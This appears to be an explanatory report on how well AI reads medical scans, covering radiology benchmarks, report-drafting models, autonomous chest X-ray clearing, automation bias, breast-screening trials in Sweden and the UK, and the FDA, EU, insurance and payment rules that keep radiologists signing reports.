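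The two results are consistent because the scoring subtracts points for confident mistakes. At ten points a case, a reader who gets 60 cases out of 100 right with full confidence and answers "I don't know" to the rest earns 600 points, while one who is confidently wrong about the other 40 earns 200. Several of the leading models made many confident mistakes, and the lab believes some would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built for medicine did worse than the leading general ones because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

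For software working alone, the score that includes confidence is more relevant, because the hospital can send a scan to a radiologist if the software reports that it is unsure, but nobody catches a confident mistake. Overconfidence may be easier to fix than misreading scans, though. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was already the best of the 16 at recognising which cases to hand over, although it wasn't the most accurate. AI companies have released newer models since July, so the remaining gap may be smaller by now.

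A good result on RadLE would leave much of a radiologist's work untested. Most hospital scans are not diagnostic puzzles, and a radiologist who reads thousands of them has to avoid missing the few that show serious disease. The test also requires only one diagnosis per case. In the earlier example of the woman with abdominal pain, a reader who correctly named the pancreatic tumour would get full marks even after overlooking a second tumour in the kidney.

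### Models that draft the whole report

One of the larger comparisons of report-drafting models with radiologists is the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, which the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham ran with the American College of Radiology. Its 113 participants made 2,840 evaluations across 117 cases. They judged drafts by Harrison.Rad 1, a model from the company Harrison.ai, clinically acceptable 65.4 per cent of the time, compared with 79.6 per cent for radiologists' own reports, according to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026).

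In a separate study, radiologists at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital compared four drafting models. Harrison.Rad 1 had the lowest rate of invented findings, 5.7 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 53.8 per cent for the worst model.

Harrison.ai has since replaced the model with Harrison.Rad 1.5, which was trained on about 6.5 million examinations and reads plain X-rays and mammograms, but not CT or MRI. In the company's own tests, it was the only system to pass a simulation of part of the qualifying exam for British radiologists. The older model had already scored 51.4 out of 60 on a simulation of the exam's rapid-reading part, which only 40 to 59 per cent of human candidates pass at their first attempt. Examiners choose the cases in an exam, but a pass puts the software's drafts of plain X-rays at about the level of a doctor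 finishing training.

*From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese team's prospective trial of Janus-Pro-CXR, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports and is small enough to run on a laptop. The trial followed patients as they arrived instead of using old scans. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited the model's draft while another wrote a report without it, and a senior radiologist finalised the result. The juniors who had drafts wrote better reports in less time.

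The software's unedited drafts did less well. In the trial, at least three of the expert judges preferred the software's report to the radiologist's in 30 per cent of cases. In an earlier comparison on 300 old images, they preferred it to the published report in 15.1 per cent. The model was good at spotting tubes, fluid around the lung and collapsed lungs, but weak on fractures and thickening of the lung's lining. It has only one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so drafting software can do at least this well.

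*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, December 2026) describes a test of Aidoc's First Read, a commercial drafting tool, on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. Radiologists who used it made significantly fewer major errors. This is good evidence for combining doctor and software, but it doesn't show how many errors the drafts contained before a radiologist corrected them.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays without a doctor

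To clear normal X-rays on its own, as Katz proposed, software only has to be right about the patients it clears and doesn't have to name the disease in the rest.

In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues at the Moscow health department's radiology centre reviewed 11 studies of software that classifies chest x-rays autonomously. The average sensitivity was 97.8 per cent and the average specificity 94.8 per cent, and they concluded that the software is ready for clinical use. But the results varied widely between studies, as six of them show.

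| Where | X-rays | Abnormal X-rays the software wrongly cleared | Normal X-rays it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | almost all |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 72.5% |
| South Korea, health screening | 5,887 | 18 of 650 (2.8%) | 47.9% |
| Singapore, one hospital | 20,944 | 299 of 12,711 (2.4%) | 69.1% |
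| Denmark, hospital patients | 1,529 | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 28.0% |
| England, East Kent hospitals | 993 | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 78.7% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of threshold. The Indian software cleared nearly every normal X-ray, but also a third of the abnormal ones. The Danish software missed about one abnormal X-ray in 100 but left radiologists to read 72 per cent of the normal ones, so it would have saved them little work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites the same trade-off. When developers set software to catch more than 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays, the share of normal ones it clears drops to between 28 and 67 per cent.

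In the Emirates the software cleared about 936,000 X-rays, of which 749, or 8 in every 10,000, were abnormal. That rate is low partly because few of the people tested had anything wrong with them, as is also true of Lubarsky's 3 in 10,000 for breast screening. The software missed nearly 4 per cent of all the abnormal X-rays.

The most impressive result in the review is the Moscow group's own. On 575,549 X-rays from the general population, their software cleared 54.8 per cent, missed 290 abnormal images and raised no false alarms. But those figures imply that 45 per cent of the X-rays were abnormal, and the review gives the usual share as 1 to 20 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the group counted every X-ray the software passed to a doctor as abnormal. In that case false alarms were impossible, so the perfect specificity is meaningless, and the reported sensitivity of 99.9 per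 cent is too high. With 290 misses, the sensitivity would be 99 per cent if 5 per cent of the X-rays were abnormal, and 95 per cent if 1 per cent were.

Only the Moscow and Singapore studies were prospective, and Vasilev and colleagues judged five of the 11 to be at high risk of bias. The error counts also aren't compared with those of radiologists. A tired radiologist reading hundreds of normal X-rays misses some abnormal ones too, and a hospital deciding whether to use the software needs to know whether the software misses more.

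Researchers also disagree about what "normal" means. An X-ray that is unremarkable for an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease would be worrying in a healthy 25-year-old, and some unusual appearances are expected after an operation. Nash and colleagues want the profession to agree on a definition before any hospital uses such software on its own, which UK law currently forbids. They also point out that a patient with a normal X-ray can need further tests. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan, but software that analyses only the image doesn't have the patient's history or symptoms.

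### The answer for each kind of scan

Hinton's claim is closest to true for chest X-rays. Software matched radiologists on single findings, such as fluid or a collapsed lung, by 2018. It now marks more abnormalities than inexperienced doctors do, though some of them aren't there. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* reports a comparison from July 2026 in which a senior radiologist marked 600 abnormalities on a set of chest X-rays, two young radiologists marked 406 and 452, and the software marked 730. The software marked 173 nodules and the senior radiologist 92. If the senior radiologist was right, at least 81 of the software's nodules were false alarms.

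The exam result of Harrison.Rad 1.5 suggests that drafting software has reached roughly the standard of a newly qualified radiologist on X-rays of bones, the spine and the abdomen. The same company's evidence on mammograms is weaker because it compares the model with other software, and Lubarsky's figures for breast screening are too incomplete to make up for that.

On CT and MRI, the best general models are nearly as good as radiologists at diagnosing difficult cases, and specialised models can match experts on prostate cancer when the images are good. Radiologists still did better on RadLE 2.0 once the scoring penalised confident mistakes. AI and radiologists are harder to compare on ultrasound because the operator decides what to look at while moving the probe, and the first RadLE contained no ultrasound cases.

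None of these tests measured how well software handles an ordinary week of CT and MRI work. In such a test, the software would read every scan from start to finish, with access to the patient's records and earlier images, and specialists would compare its unedited reports with those of radiologists who had read the same scans. The general models have improved so quickly since 2025 that a failure on such a test in 2026 might soon be out of date.

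## Does AI save radiologists time and improve their decisions?

Hospitals nearly always use imaging AI alongside a radiologist, so its value depends on both its accuracy and how well radiologists work with it. AI saves the most time in breast screening programmes where two people read every mammogram. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, it cut the number of readings by 44 per cent and helped radiologists find more cancers. There is much less evidence that AI saves time where one radiologist reads each scan, and some tools add work.

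### Computer-aided detection

Radiologists had software to help them long before deep learning. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the radiologist decided what to do about them. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists with CAD were more accurate than those without it. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it, according to Mousa. Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010) found in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* that by 2008 radiologists were using CAD on three-quarters of American screening mammograms.

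Computer-aided detection (CAD) gave disappointing results in ordinary clinics. Fenton and colleagues analysed 430,000 screening mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. Doctors at the seven clinics that adopted CAD carried out 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Their overall accuracy fell, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

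The sample was small, with only seven clinics in their first years of using the software. They had chosen to buy it, so they may also have differed from the other clinics in other ways. But later research had similar results. Mousa describes a review of 27 studies that compared CAD with a second human reader. With CAD, radiologists didn't find more cancers, and they called about 10 per cent more women back for further tests. A second human reader found more cancers and slightly reduced the number of women called back. Medicare stopped paying extra for CAD in 2018.

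One reason for the failure was the number of false marks. The CAD system that British researchers tested in the early 2000s marked about 90 per cent of cancers, but it also put an average of two marks on each woman's mammograms. Screening finds cancer in roughly 5 women in 1,000, so a radiologist would have to consider about 400 marks for every woman found to have cancer, nearly all of them false alarms.

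### Automation bias

CAD could also do harm by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. They deliberately chose many cancers that CAD had missed, and in 20 of the 30 it had marked either nothing or the wrong place. Twenty British readers, all of whom had used the same software in an earlier trial, read the mammograms with CAD's marks and recognised only 52 per cent of the cancers.

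To check whether these cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers gave the same mammograms without the marks to 19 other readers, who found 68 per cent of the cancers, according to Mousa. The gap between the two groups was widest for the cancers that CAD had missed. Many readers using CAD had apparently taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.

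The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. But 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, which makes it less likely that the unaided group did better because it was more qualified. The experiment doesn't give a good estimate of CAD's average effect, because the software missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a tenth in normal use. The researchers also hid the high miss rate from the readers by keeping the number of correct marks close to what they usually saw.

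Newer experiments have found the same bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, they gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

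### Why a radiologist with AI may do no better than one without

In principle, a radiologist and software should do better together than either alone, because they make different mistakes. Langlotz gives the example of software that finds 95 per cent of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.5 per cent of the nodules would be missed by both. To get that result, the radiologist has to accept the software's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

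*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) describes an experiment with 140 radiologists and 15 findings on chest X-rays, in which AI helped some radiologists and made others meaningfully worse. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit. This is compatible with the mammography experiment, where experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, because a radiologist who resists bad advice may also resist good advice and so gain little overall.

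*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) suggests why the gains are so uneven. In this experiment, professional radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with the software's estimate and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the software's estimate did not reliably do so, even though the software performed well.

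The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. The radiologists gave the software's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated its assessment as independent of theirs, when both came largely from the same image.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10 per cent of patients of a certain kind have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow and raises the probability to 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, so the shadow has multiplied the odds by nine. The software also gives 50 per cent. If its estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability is still 50 per cent. A radiologist who treats the estimate as independent evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and wrongly arrives at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

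Now suppose the radiologist sees nothing informative and stays at 10 per cent, while the software picks up a faint sign and gives 50 per cent. The correct estimate is then 50 per cent. A radiologist who gives the software's evidence half its proper weight multiplies the odds by three instead of nine and ends up with odds of 1 to 3, or 25 per cent.

Radiologists become too confident when the software repeats what they already know, and they give too little weight to new information from it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can stop making these errors, it is usually better to give a case to the software alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist using the software.

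This may be consistent with the research on automation bias, in which people trusted the software too much. Radiologists may relax when the software marks nothing, and still dismiss a warning when they can't see what caused it.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI can help comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women who came for routine screening to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is usual in Europe.

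In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that software called Transpara first gave each woman's mammograms in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the images without the marks first. They were told to recall the women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the software was obviously wrong. A radiologist made every decision to recall a woman or clear her.

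The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next screening.

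| | AI group | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with practically no change in the rate of false alarms. The main purpose of the trial was to check that using AI didn't lead to many more interval cancers, which tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, but the true effect could lie anywhere between 35 per cent fewer and 18 per cent more, so the trial showed that AI was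 not much worse on this measure but did not show that it was better.

The benefit to the women of finding these extra cancers is less clear. The women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Screening found 76 more in the AI group, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been found then, at a later stage, and screening is meant to find these early. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case treatment was unnecessary.

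Hernström and colleagues have some evidence that the extra cancers mattered. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. The next round of screening should help show whether the extra cancers mattered, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI found them earlier.

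The trial counted readings but did not record how long they took, so Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved among the first 80,000 women by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 women's mammograms an hour. On that basis, AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. The true saving may be smaller, because the readings avoided were second readings of mammograms with low scores, which are probably quicker to read than average.

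All the readings took place at one centre, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. They also knew which group each woman was in. A less experienced team might rely on the software more, or recall more women when reading alone.

The scores suggest that AI could reduce the number of readings much further. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7. Only six of the 244 cancers that screening found were among them, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms. If the software had cleared these women by itself, radiologists would have done about 81 per cent fewer readings than in the control group, instead of 44 per cent fewer. But the trial has not tested this, and no doctor would have looked at the mammograms of three-quarters of the women.

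### Replacing the second reader in Britain

In the UK, two readers also judge each mammogram, and an arbitration panel decides if they disagree. Some centres use arbitration even when both readers want to recall the woman. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if software replaced the second reader. Google made the software and employs some of the researchers.

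The study used old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, so it affected nobody's care. It kept the first reader's original decision, replaced the second reader's with the software's, and had 22 readers work in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. The two methods performed about equally well by a demanding standard, the share of cancers diagnosed in the following 39 months that each one found. The human pair found 48.0 per cent of these cancers, and the pair of human and software found 49.2 per cent. Specificity was 96.5 and 96.8 per cent respectively.

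Readings fell by 46 per cent, but arbitrations rose by 53 per cent because the software disagreed with the first reader more often than a second human had. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, they rose by 142 per cent. The researchers assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, so they estimated a smaller saving in time than in readings, about 40 per cent. Applying the same assumption to their published totals gives about 34 per cent, which is closer to the 32.1 per cent in the companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

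The arbitration panels also removed most of the software's advantage. Before arbitration, a human paired with the software had flagged 32 per cent of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15 per cent for two humans. After arbitration, the figures were 9 and 6 per cent. In 93 cases the software had correctly flagged a woman with cancer for recall and the panel overruled it.

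The panels had good reasons to doubt the software, so their mistakes are understandable. The researchers could check the position of the tumour in 84 of those cases, and in 36 the software had marked the wrong place, so it was right only by luck. The panels also correctly rejected 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the software. Twelve considered it unreliable when earlier images were available, since it can't compare a new mammogram with an old one. Radiologists who underrate software in the way Agarwal and colleagues describe will still lose some of what it finds.

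### Why one reader saves less than two

AI saves so much work in European breast screening because the programmes have every mammogram read twice. Software can take over most of the second readings, which cuts the work by nearly half while a human still looks at every mammogram.

Most CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays have only one reader, and so do most mammograms in the United States. Software can save time on these images only by speeding up that reading or by clearing some images without a doctor, which is illegal in many places.

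Adding software to an unchanged routine usually means more work. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran software on the mammograms of 10,889 women while two people read them as usual, without seeing its results. The software flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. Readers looked at these mammograms again, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. This benefited the patients but increased the workload by 6 per cent. If only one person had read each mammogram, the same number of extra reviews would have added about 12 per cent.

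Of the extra reviews, 63 per cent took no more than 30 seconds. The researchers also simulated using the same software as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman was healthy. Combined with the extra reviews, this would have cut the workload by up to 31 per cent while still finding the 11 cancers. The saving falls to 19 per cent if three people, instead of one, arbitrate each disputed case. The same researchers report that AI has cut reading by 33.5 per cent in Denmark's Capital Region, where it is part of routine breast screening.

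### Triage tools and drafted reports

Radiologists who use triage tools still have as many scans to read as before. Beger and colleagues report that the tools meaningfully shorten the time to diagnosis, but find no documentation that triage frees radiologists for more complex work. A false alarm also wastes time, since the radiologist has to stop reading another scan to look at one that could have waited.

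Software that drafts the report is more likely to save a single reader time, as it did for the junior radiologists in the Chinese trial of Janus-Pro-CXR. But speech recognition already does the typing, so a draft mainly saves the effort of composing the text. The radiologist still has to look through the whole scan to notice anything the draft left out.

How much more time AI drafts can save depends on how often they are right. In the Healthcare AI Challenge, about one in three of Harrison.Rad 1's drafts fell short, and a radiologist can't tell which without checking them all. Better models should reduce the number of corrections, but radiologists will spend less time checking only if they come to trust the drafts, which would increase the risk of automation bias.

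### How many radiologists use AI

Adoption figures depend on what they count. The UK figure of 75 per cent is the share of departments using AI, and a department counts even if only a few of its radiologists use a single tool. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all. She also cites a 2025 survey in which only 19 per cent of the respondents who had begun to try out or introduce AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

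Doctors who use AI have often had little training in it. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey reported by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of doctors said they had received no training in AI, and 11 per cent said they had received a lot. The survey covered doctors in general, so radiologists may be better prepared. Beger and colleagues, two of whom have financial ties to companies that sell imaging AI, report that most radiology departments lack the staff and equipment to keep checking how well their AI tools perform.

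Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests monitoring the radiologists as well as the software. If a tool is 95 per cent accurate and a radiologist accepts its answer 99 times out of 100, she would have someone talk to that radiologist. She also wants tools to show a confidence level with each answer, because no radiologist can learn the weaknesses of every system they use.

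## Why does a person still have to sign the report?

Even a radiologist who accepts the software's answer 99 times out of 100 still signs every report and is responsible for any mistakes. To do without that signature, an American hospital would need software that the FDA allows to work alone, an insurer willing to cover its errors and a payer willing to pay for its readings. For most scans, none of these exists. European rules are less strict and already allow software to clear some normal mammograms and chest X-rays without a doctor.

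### What the FDA requires

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Any new kind of device starts in class III, the highest, where the maker needs full premarket approval. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to move the device to class II. The FDA then writes "special controls", the tests and labelling that every later device of that kind needs (Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, 2026).

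Later makers can use a quicker procedure called 510(k). They have to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and any technical differences raise no new safety questions. About 97 per cent of the AI devices authorised by mid-2023 went through 510(k), according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

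Whether a doctor has to sign depends on the tool's intended use. The maker of an assistive or triage tool tells the FDA that a doctor will read every scan, so the tool only has to match others already on sale. Mousa explains that the maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the software will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is beyond what it can read. The FDA asks for more because, without a doctor checking the scans, a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

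A maker therefore can't turn an assistive tool into an autonomous one by pointing to its good results. Working alone is a different intended use, so the old clearance doesn't count as a precedent. In January 2026, the FDA cleared a triage tool from the company Aidoc that checks abdominal CT scans for 14 urgent conditions. For the 11 conditions that were new, sensitivity averaged 97 per cent and specificity 98 per cent. If false alarms for the 11 were unrelated, about one patient in five with none of these conditions would get at least one (1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20). Radiologists using a triage tool would lose some time checking these false alarms, but if the software signed its own reports, these patients would be told that they might have an emergency.

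### How many devices the FDA has authorised

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, the latest authorised on 29 June. By the end of March, 1,164 of the 1,524 devices then on the list were for radiology, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. If that 76 per cent share has held, about 1,230 are now for radiology.

The list is a rough guide. The FDA says that the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not comprehensive, because staff find the devices mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries. It also includes many products that do not interpret scans, such as MRI scanners that use AI to sharpen the image. One consultancy counted 295 AI devices for 2025, of which 35 were ultrasound or MRI systems and only 14 were triage tools. About a third of the authorisations from 2022 to 2024 were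 for new versions of existing devices.

A place on the list also does not mean that a device has improved anyone's health. IntuitionLabs cites a study of 691 AI devices authorised by July 2023, in which six makers cited a randomised trial and three reported patient outcomes. Among models from 2024 whose makers said how many hospitals had supplied the test data, 38 per cent were tested on data from only one hospital.

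### Does a retrained model need fresh clearance?

Mousa writes that a maker who retrains a model needs new approval. That is still the usual rule for any change that could affect safety or performance, but the maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and the results each must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then release those changes without applying again.

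The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and 30 of the 295 devices in the 2025 count had such a plan. In February 2023, the FDA authorised an early example, Caption Health's software for estimating how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The special controls, which the FDA added to its regulations in June 2026, require makers of such software to publish a version history and explain how they will tell users about each change. A plan can't make an assistive tool autonomous, because the device has to keep its intended use.

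Most makers still go back to the FDA when they change a device. The consultancy Innolitics found 86 AI authorisations for the second quarter of 2026, of which 12 were "Special" 510(k)s, a shorter procedure for changes to a maker's own device. One of the 12 was for an update to Lunit's mammography software.

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes the report-drafting model Harrison.Rad, petitioned the FDA to let makers that already had one clearance skip the review of later detection, diagnosis and triage tools, provided that they monitored them after release. The RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, objected that this would also let entirely new products into hospitals without review. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. One reason, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that over several years the agency had put every application for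 one type of detection software on hold, each time partly because of weak test methods or results, although many of the makers had obtained clearances before. The refusal became final on 17 September, according to a Taiwanese news report, 康 (2026), *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

Software that drafts whole reports is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports, one of them from Aidoc. Harrison.ai's drafting software received the designation in November, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up review but does not allow a company to sell the product. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess the risks of generative devices and test them before and after release.

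### An autonomous device that works

In April 2018, after a trial at 10 primary care clinics, the FDA authorised IDx-DR through a De Novo request. The software, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes (diabetic retinopathy). It doesn't read radiology scans, so it is evidence about the rules rather than about radiologists.

The label allows the software to examine only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The clinic must supply two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils them, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

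The maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries product liability insurance and promises in its contract to reimburse the clinic for damages caused by a wrong result, but only if the clinic followed the label. A clinic that used the software on a patient with known retinopathy, for example, would have to pay the damages itself.

A company can offer these terms more easily for one disease than for a whole scan. The software checks for a single condition, the next step after a doubtful photograph is obvious, and many of the patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. A company that made the same promise for abdominal CT would have to cover every tumour, blood clot and burst appendix that its software missed.

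### What Europe allows

Medical software sold in the European Union needs a CE mark, which certifies that it meets EU safety rules. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained one for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara received certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screening examinations without a radiologist in 32 European countries.

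A certificate lets the company sell the software for that purpose, but national law and each screening programme still determine whether anyone may use it that way.

The EU's AI Act treats most imaging AI as "high-risk", and Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, overrule a result and switch the system off. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a radiologist to sign every report, although some readers who commented on the forecasts by Beger and colleagues took it to mean that. A hospital could plausibly comply by having a radiologist supervise the software, check samples of its work and stop it when something goes wrong.

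Regulators have not had to settle the point, because the duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Who pays for a mistake?

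When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue the person who signed the report. Mistaken diagnoses account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and radiologists are often sued. If nobody signed, the hospital, the referring doctor and the software company might each blame the others. Rishi Seth, a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, points out in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that vendors expressly disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. Rad AI makes software for radiologists, so he has an interest in radiologists keeping their jobs.

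Insurers have responded by excluding unsupervised software from coverage. Mousa quotes standard wording under which "coverage applies solely to interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". The insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion".

Insurers may refuse to cover the software even if it makes no more mistakes than people do, because its mistakes can happen all at once. Suppose that 100 radiologists together read a million scans a year and make one costly error per 1,000 scans. Their errors are largely unrelated, so the total will be close to 1,000 nearly every year. If one program instead reads the same million scans, it might make only 500 costly errors in 99 years out of 100, but 50,000 in the other year because a faulty update goes unnoticed. The average is still about 1,000 a year, but an insurer covering the software has to be ready for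 50,000 claims in a year, while one covering the radiologists has to be ready for 1,000 or slightly more.

A signature reduces this risk only if the radiologist would catch the bad update's mistakes. If all 100 radiologists are used to agreeing with the program, they will sign the same errors, and their insurers will have to pay. Regular checks on a sample of scans might protect patients better, because they could reveal the fault after a few days. One correction would then fix it everywhere, whereas 100 people who each make their own mistakes have to be corrected separately.

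### Who gets paid for a reading?

For each scan, Medicare pays a technical fee for the scanner and its staff, and a professional fee for the doctor's interpretation and written report. If no doctor reads the scan, nobody can bill the professional fee. Medicare can also pay for using an AI tool, but by mid-2024 it had set payments for only about 10 of the AI devices on the FDA's list. The law firm Reed Smith notes that payment is often limited to assistive tools.

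An American hospital that replaced its own radiologists with autonomous software would therefore save their pay but lose the fees they bring in. The "major savings" Katz expects depend on insurers continuing to pay something for readings done without a doctor. Seth argues that the savings would be small, since radiologists' salaries make up less than 1 per cent of hospitals' operating costs. That figure understates what the country spends on readings, because many radiologists belong to independent groups that bill separately.

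In 2026 Medicare also began to assume that doctors are getting faster, and introduced an "efficiency adjustment" that cut the value of their work by 2.5 per cent for most services not paid by time, including reading scans. A radiologist now has to read about 2.6 per cent more scans to earn the same credit. A separate one-year 2.5 per cent rise in fees offset much of the loss in 2026. The cut applies whether or not the radiologist uses AI, so it rewards those who use software to read faster, but it gives nobody a reason to let software read alone.

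The incentive is different where a public health service pays radiologists a salary, as in Sweden and the UK, because the service keeps whatever it saves on readings. This may be one reason autonomous tools are starting to be used in Europe.

### Do the rules protect patients or jobs?

Hospital executives such as Katz argue that the rules protect radiologists' jobs and harm patients. The best argument for this view is that the rules compare software with a radiologist who reads the scan promptly, while real patients may wait weeks for a radiologist or have to go elsewhere. Where software makes very few mistakes, having a doctor check each result also takes time that other patients need. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists spent about 100 hours per cancer found among women the software had rated as low risk, at the reading speed the researchers assumed. They might have saved more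 lives by spending those hours on CT scans of patients with symptoms.

New York State could not make the change Katz wants on its own, at least for mammograms, because the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified doctor to interpret them.

Many radiologists say that requiring a signature catches errors and keeps someone accountable. The evidence that it catches errors is mixed. In the London study of breast screening, the arbitration panels rejected most of the software's false alarms but also some of its correct warnings. The FDA also doubts that radiologists can monitor the software. When Harrison.ai's petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice a faulty tool by looking at the images, the FDA answered that the truth about a patient often isn't known until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. After a suspicious mammogram, for example,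 it may take a biopsy to find out. This is a good reason to test software thoroughly before release and not to rely on the signature afterwards.

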